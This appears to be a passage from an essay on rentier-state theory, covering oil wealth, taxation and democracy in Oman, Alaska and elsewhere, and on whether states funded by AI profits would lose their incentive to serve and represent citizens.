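Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, asked more generally whether earlier democracy protects a country. They studied 12 developing countries, starting from each country's peak in oil discoveries, after which new finds begin to dwindle. They compared each country with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of countries without such a peak, chosen so that the mix resembled the country before its peak. India's twin, for example, was about 52% Japan, 43% Costa Rica and 5% Nepal. If India's democracy score had later fallen well below the twin's, oil would have been a likely cause.

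India's level of democracy did not fall significantly, and neither did Colombia's. These were the only two countries in the group with strong democracies before the peak, and most of the others did worse than their twins in the long run. But two countries are a small sample, and India never depended on oil. In the years before its peak, rents from all natural resources came to about 2% of its GDP.

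Venezuela relied on oil more than Norway did. It had held competitive elections since 1958, but its democracy broke down under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. Oil revenue paid for many of Chávez's popular programmes when prices were high. But Maduro's government stripped the elected assembly of its powers in 2017, when that revenue had collapsed, so plentiful oil money cannot fully explain the breakdown.

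Prichard and colleagues come closest to testing whether losing tax dependence endangers an existing democracy. The share of revenue that came from taxes had a significant effect on whether democracies survived, but non-tax revenue by itself did not. A democracy that raised 90% of its revenue from taxes had a less than 1% chance of becoming an autocracy in a given year. For one that raised 20%, the chance was about 7%. If those risks stayed constant for ten years, about one in fifteen democracies at the 90% level would become autocracies, compared with slightly more than half at the 20% level.

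The 7% estimate is too uncertain to be alarming. It rests on data for 1990 to 2010 that contain only 16 transitions to autocracy, and its margin of error runs from no risk to about 19%. It is also for a country with an income of about $2,700 per person, far poorer than Norway.

### Schools without votes

An autocrat with oil may still treat his people well. Oman began exporting oil in 1967, but Sultan Said bin Taimur spent little of the money on his subjects, and in 1970 the country had three schools. By then Marxist-led rebels controlled much of the southern province of Dhofar. That year Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British help and spent heavily on schools, clinics and roads as well as on fighting the rebels.

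In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog argue that the rebellion explains the generosity. Rulers of oil states provide welfare for the masses when they face a movement that wants to overthrow the whole system, because they need to win over the people it might recruit. Eibl and Hertog also tested the argument statistically on oil-rich states around the world.

Equatorial Guinea had no comparable rebellion. Large-scale oil production began in the 1990s and for a time made the country one of the richest in Africa per person. President Teodoro Obiang, in power since 1979, and his family grew very wealthy, while young children continued to die at many times the Omani rate.

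So a ruler who doesn't need his people's money may still need them not to revolt. Omanis got schools and hospitals this way, but very little power, since the sultan still appoints the government and issues laws by decree. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, found a similar split between welfare and representation in countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950. The discoveries raised incomes and education and reduced infant deaths, but weakened democratic institutions.

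### Do people watch windfalls less closely?

Rentier theory also assumes that ordinary people care less about how a government spends money they did not pay in. The political scientist Laura Paler tested this in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a district in Java, Indonesia. She randomly varied whether people thought of the district's budget as coming from their taxes or from a windfall, and how much they learned about the way officials spent it.

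People who were thinking about taxes monitored the budget more and were readier to act against the incumbent than people who were thinking about a windfall. But when people had better information about spending, the two groups took similar amounts of political action. The windfall seems to have made people less inclined to look into the budget without making them less angry about what they found.

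Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner and colleagues, however, found that people in Ghana and Uganda demanded as much accountability for oil and aid revenue as for taxes. They varied whether people heard that government money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid, and then measured how far people would go to hold officials to account for it (*Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes in Ghana and Uganda*, 2019).

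These experiments mostly changed what people were thinking about, and a real tax bill might have a stronger effect. In Kananga a real tax did raise participation, but Weigel compared it with no tax rather than with a windfall. Together, the studies suggest that people monitor windfalls somewhat less closely than taxes when they know little about the budget, and that publishing the accounts may remove much of that difference. The bigger difference is probably that angry taxpayers may be able to withhold their money, which people can't do when officials waste or steal oil revenue.

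### Paying the money out and taxing it back

Some economists would therefore give citizens the oil income first, so that they notice when the government takes some of it. Todd Moss, then at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, promoted one version in *Oil to Cash* (2011). The government would pay oil income to citizens in equal shares, known as citizen dividends, and then tax part of it back to fund services.

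Suppose oil brings in $1,000 per person and public services cost $600. The government could keep $600 and pay out $400, or it could pay out $1,000 and collect $600 in tax. Each person ends up with $400 either way. But in the second case everyone knows how much oil money there is, and the government has to ask for its share. People also tend to resent losing money they already have more than never receiving it. The second option would also require the government to build a register of citizens and a working tax office.

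Moss's scheme reproduces the feeling of being taxed better than a taxpayer's bargaining power. The merchant in the earlier example could move his wealth abroad, but citizens cannot move the oilfield. If the government deducts the $600 before paying the dividend, people have nothing to withhold. If it collects the tax afterwards, it can punish anyone who refuses to pay by stopping their next dividend. In the notation used for the merchant, $m$ is close to zero, so citizens would have to defend the dividend by voting or protesting.

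Alaska has tested how well that works, at least where people can vote. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to save part of the state's oil income in a Permanent Fund, and since 1982 almost every resident has received a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Alaska did not adopt the other half of the scheme, which is to tax some of the money back, and it abolished its personal income tax in 1980.

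For more than thirty years the dividend was hard to cut. In 1999, when oil prices were low, the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and more than 80% said no. After oil prices fell again, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment roughly in half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. It ruled that the dividend needs the legislature's approval every year like other spending, because the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payment.

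Walker dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend. Legislators have usually paid less than the old formula would give, because the alternatives were new taxes or deeper cuts to schools and other services. Alaskans could make cutting the dividend politically risky, which delayed a cut for decades, but they could not prevent one.

Iranians had much less protection. In 2010 their government began paying almost everyone 455,000 rials a month to make up for cuts in fuel subsidies. It then left the amount unchanged for about a decade, while inflation destroyed most of its value.

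## Does the argument carry over to states financed by AI?

Oil gave some governments an income that hardly depended on their people's work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to do the same for governments in general, including rich democracies that have relied on taxes for generations. They mean artificial general intelligence, which is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

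*The Intelligence Curse* argues, roughly, that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten a ruler's hold on power through votes or revolt.

1. AI comes to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, and companies that refuse to use it lose to rivals that do.
2. Wages shrink, and income goes to the owners of AI systems, chips, energy and land.
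3. Governments collect less tax from wages and more from the companies that make and use AI.
4. Schools and safety nets stop paying for themselves, because a better-trained population no longer brings in more tax.
5. Governments therefore lose their incentive to invest in people, and one that taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income risks falling behind other countries.
6. People without wages lack the economic power to demand anything, so at best they live on charity.

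These steps are about spending, and a government can neglect schools without cancelling elections. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) directly claims that a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits will have little reason to keep its citizens represented. The claim relies on the example of rentier states, which is a problem because most of them were autocracies before the oil money arrived.

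Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Saudi Arabia has a reason to build up other industries and a workforce for them because its oil will run out, but AI will not run out. An oil state also needs human soldiers and officials, whom AI and robots could replace. Kulveit and colleagues point out that security forces can refuse a government's orders, or stand aside while others overthrow it, which limits how much harm the government can do to the population they come from. Automation would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might stop a protest before it began. The best-armed rulers Hariri and Wingender studied still needed pilots willing to fire, but a ruler with autonomous drones might not.

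This danger does not depend on where the money comes from. Levi's theory implies that a government with automated police could ignore its people even if it got all its revenue from income tax, because force would no longer be much more expensive than consent. This is an inference, since her work predates the debate about AI. Von Knebel's (2026) literature review in *Tearing at the Seams?* ranks the dangers differently, with automated labour and rising inequality as the greatest threats to democracies, and automated armies and cheaper repression as contributing factors. Oman's history gives some reason to doubt that ranking, at least for autocracies, because its rulers did not need their people's taxes and became generous only when they faced an armed rebellion.

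### How much governments depend on wages

The fiscal argument requires wages to be a large source of revenue now and a small one later. They are a large source now. The table shows average shares of tax revenue in 2023 for the 38 mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), from its *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025).

| Tax | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
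| Social security contributions | 25.5% |
| Personal income tax | 23.7% |
| Value added tax | 20.5% |
| Other taxes on consumption | 10.8% |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% |
| Property taxes | 5.1% |

Personal income tax also falls on pensions, investments and the self-employed, but employees' pay provided most of it in all 29 countries that supplied a breakdown. Taxes on wages therefore probably make up between 37% and 49% of the total. They matter more in the United States, where *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026) puts taxes on labour at two-thirds of federal revenue.

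Drago and Laine suggest testing whether the curse has begun by checking whether a state's revenue looks more like Norway's (about 30% from oil) or Saudi Arabia's (75%) than like the OECD average. In 2024 there was little sign of the curse. Social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 countries, according to the OECD (2025), and personal income tax revenue rose in 28. In a wider group of 43 countries and territories, corporate tax revenue fell in 22 and rose in 17, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. Over a longer period, corporate tax rose from an average of 12.3% of tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023 across 135 jurisdictions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026), but most of that rise came too early for AI to explain it.

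The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) doubts that dependence on wages will end. It argues that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell sharply for many years, and that displaced workers will mostly find new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of technology. That may hold for AI that automates only some jobs, but it does not answer Drago and Laine, who assume that AI could do the new jobs too.

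Even partial automation could strain budgets. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled the European Union, where governments take 37.0% of labour income and 19.6% of capital income. When income moves from workers to owners of capital, tax revenue falls behind the economy by

$$(\tau_L - \tau_K) \times \Delta s,$$

where $\tau_L$ and $\tau_K$ are the two tax rates and $\Delta s$ is the fall in labour's share of income. In their main scenario, capital takes over a further 5 percentage points of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 in public services. The economy grows by 12%, labour's share falls by about 4.5 points, and the revenue gap is (0.370 − 0.196) × 4.5, or about 0.8% of the economy.

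The deficit rises by 0.87 points if public services grow as people come to want more of them, and falls by 1.54 points if the government keeps services at today's level. A government would therefore gain about 2.4 points by refusing to let schools and hospitals grow with the economy, which gives some idea of the temptation that Drago and Laine describe.

In this scenario, though, European governments would still depend largely on taxing wages. At the model's tax rates, labour's share would have to fall from about 52% to about 35% before taxes on capital brought in more than taxes on labour. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues cite a fall of about 5 percentage points in companies' labour share worldwide between 1975 and 2012. Their scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts, and AI might advance much faster than earlier technology did.

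If AI made labour less important, governments would have to change what they tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide this change into two stages in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. In the first, labour loses its importance but people still do most of the consuming, so governments should rely mainly on consumption taxes, which reach income from any source once someone spends it. A 25% sales tax, for example, has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth.

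In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use much of it for their own operations, so taxes on human consumption would not reach that share. Governments would then have to tax AI capital. In a simple version of the model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. Only this second stage closely resembles the AI-financed state that the curse argument describes, because in the first stage governments still collect most of their revenue from taxes on human consumption.

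### Countries that import AI

Drago and Laine's third step assumes that a government can tax the companies that replace its workers, which is easiest when those companies are domestic. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examined a scenario for the United States in which AI speeds up growth and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Federal debt after 30 years is still lower than in official projections, by 49% of GDP, but the reduction would have been 94% of GDP if the same people had received part of the extra income as wages, which the government taxes more heavily.

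A country that buys its AI from abroad could end up with weaker public finances. When Bastani and colleagues assumed that foreigners finance all the capital that automation adds, the deficit rose by 2.9 points if governments tax capital income where the owner lives, but by only 0.2 to 0.8 points if they tax capital where companies use it. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model. The lasting profit from AI leaves an importing country such as Britain as a licence fee, which ordinary corporate taxes largely miss. A levy on AI revenue earned in the country, or on the fee as it crosses the border, would tax that profit. Without such a measure, the government's tax base erodes while foreigners gradually come to own the country's capital.

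Such countries resemble buyers of oil more than producers. Their governments would be short of money and, by the logic of the fiscal contract, should need their remaining taxpayers more. But citizens might not gain power, because people whose wages are disappearing have less and less to offer a government in return for a say. Jordan's king did call an election when foreign aid ran short, but Jordanians could riot over prices and still had an economy to disrupt.

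### Who would the government have to please?

Governments that do receive AI money would mostly get it by taxing private companies, whereas oil states often own the oil. A state funded this way is still a tax state in Schumpeter's sense, with taxpayers to keep happy. Bates and Lien's model implies that influence would shift to those companies, as it did to merchants who could take their wealth abroad. Nobody has tested the model on AI companies, so this too is an inference.

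How much influence technology companies gained would depend on what the government taxed. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that these companies can already shift ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. The owner of a data centre can refuse to build another but, like the farmer with his field, cannot easily move the existing one. A government that taxed data centres would therefore have to concede less than one that taxed profits.

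Either way, ordinary people would not regain a say in government. Ten merchants who wanted a navy needed an assembly, but three AI companies could each deal directly with the finance minister. Moore's warning about private tax exemptions applies especially when the state has so few taxpayers to satisfy.

The difference between taxes and oil royalties also limits what we can learn from the statistics. Prichard and colleagues found that democracies were more likely to fail if taxes made up a small share of their revenue. A country financed by ordinary corporate taxes on AI companies would have a high tax share in their data, so the finding isn't evidence for or against the curse in such a country.

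Existing democracies also have the advantage of already holding elections and having independent courts. Most oil autocracies never had either. Drago and Laine accept that good government can break the resource curse, and they cite Norway and a study of oil discoveries by Masi and Ricciuti, but neither example shows what happens to a democracy that stops needing taxpayers.

Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but matter less. Politicians would turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and officials would leave much of the enforcement to AI. Citizens would find such a government harder to understand or criticise, and it would lose less by rolling back their rights. This is plausible but speculative, and it combines two separate problems. The first is that voters may lose control because government has become too complicated for them, which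 could happen in a country that still taxed wages. The second is that politicians may stop caring what voters want. That would be odd while voters can still remove them, because politicians want to win the next election whether government revenue comes from wages or AI profits. For the fiscal argument to hold, someone with power must also decide that elections are no longer worth holding honestly, and meet too little resistance.

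Consumption taxes give a government little reason to go on needing households if they are spending money it gave them. Suppose a government pays each adult 1,000 a month and a 25% sales tax takes back 200 when they spend it. It could have paid 800 and charged no tax. Households can withhold the 200 only by buying less, and the government supplied that money. People who spend their own wages or savings are in a stronger position. This argument is an inference, but Moss's scheme for taxing back oil dividends had the same weakness.

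People also control things that AI companies need. In *The AI curse* (August 2026), the legal scholar Holmes pointed to land, water, electricity and local permission. Holmes thinks AI can damage democracy without making people useless, because it only has to make the powerful less dependent on them. He regards local permission as one of the last kinds of leverage people have. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area, and 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed.

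He also admits how fragile it is. The US government could take the land by compulsory purchase, override local planning rules or use emergency powers over the electricity grid. Companies can also go to the next county, where people may want the property tax revenue. Refusal works best when many places refuse at once, and even then it gives most power to people who live near good sites and none to a tenant in a city with no room for a data centre.

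### What could restore the bargain?

Drago and Laine propose a three-part plan, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise. Averting means protecting the world against AI catastrophes, partly so that governments have less excuse to centralise control. Diffusing means building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and later giving everyone AI that acts for them. Democratising means tying institutions more closely to ordinary people before their economic position weakens.

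Diffusion addresses the cause most directly, since people who still earn something can withhold it. But it has to overcome the competition in Drago and Laine's own first step, because a company that keeps workers for the sake of democracy will lose to one that does not. Taxes or subsidies could make keeping workers competitive for a time, but Korinek and Lockwood warn that steering technology towards helping workers stops being effective once labour has lost most of its value.

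Several American politicians and executives have proposed taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and companies bill for. Critics cited by Wossnig object that companies decide for themselves how to divide text into tokens, and that prices are falling so fast that a fixed charge per token would soon be either crushing or trivial. Irwin and colleagues would avoid the second problem by taxing a percentage of the bill. They would collect the tax where people use the AI, so that countries that import AI get a share, and they want it in place before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

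Their version has a large gap, though. To avoid discouraging investment, it exempts businesses that use AI to produce something else. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would stop paying payroll tax on them and owe no token tax. More importantly for the fiscal contract, any tax on AI makes a government more reliant on AI companies without giving citizens more bargaining power, even if the revenue pays for schools.

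Public ownership raises the same difficulty. Korinek and Lockwood like public investment funds because they work as insurance, paying out most if AI takes over the economy, when labour tax revenue would collapse. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, go further and list nationalisation among the options if a few companies make enormous profits. A government that owned the AI companies would be much closer to an oil state than one that taxed them, because it would receive the money without having to tax anyone. Goldscheid wanted the state to have that independence. Anyone worried about representation should want strong limits on that independence, such as a fund whose spending an elected parliament must approve.

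Giving the assets to citizens would avoid some of this. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compared proposed remedies and favoured universal basic capital, in which everyone owns a share of the machines, and a basic income paid from taxes on capital. They judged the policies by their effect on inequality, which both can reduce. For political power, ownership looks better, because a government could cut a payment in its next budget but would have to confiscate shares to take them away. The shares would also be wealth that the government might want to tax. But if people can sell their shares, many will, and ownership will become concentrated again. Shares that can't be sold are closer to a government promise.

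OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has proposed a public wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. AI companies and the government would put money into the fund, which would pay its returns directly to citizens. As in Alaska, the safety of the payments would depend on who could change the rules.

Holmes objects to any society in which most people live on such payments, because they would receive income from wealth they neither own nor control and could no longer strike or withhold taxes. He fears this would keep people fed but "hollow out" their citizenship. The size of the payments would also make them an obvious target for cuts. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for every American would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

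People can depend on the state and still have political power. American pensioners rely heavily on Social Security, and politicians are wary of cutting it. But Dynan and colleagues attribute that protection to a belief that workers have earned their benefits through their contributions, and people who had never held a job could not claim to have earned an AI dividend that way. They would have to defend it with their votes, as Alaskans did for decades with partial success.

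The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer ownership to payments, and to prefer payments that are hard to cut, but not to oppose payments altogether. Someone with no wage and no dividend depends on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI, and has less time and money for politics than someone who receives payments. Holmes himself wants the public to have a claim on the gains from automation, through taxes and democratic control of the infrastructure that AI needs. People will find it easier to win such a claim while governments still need the tax on their wages.
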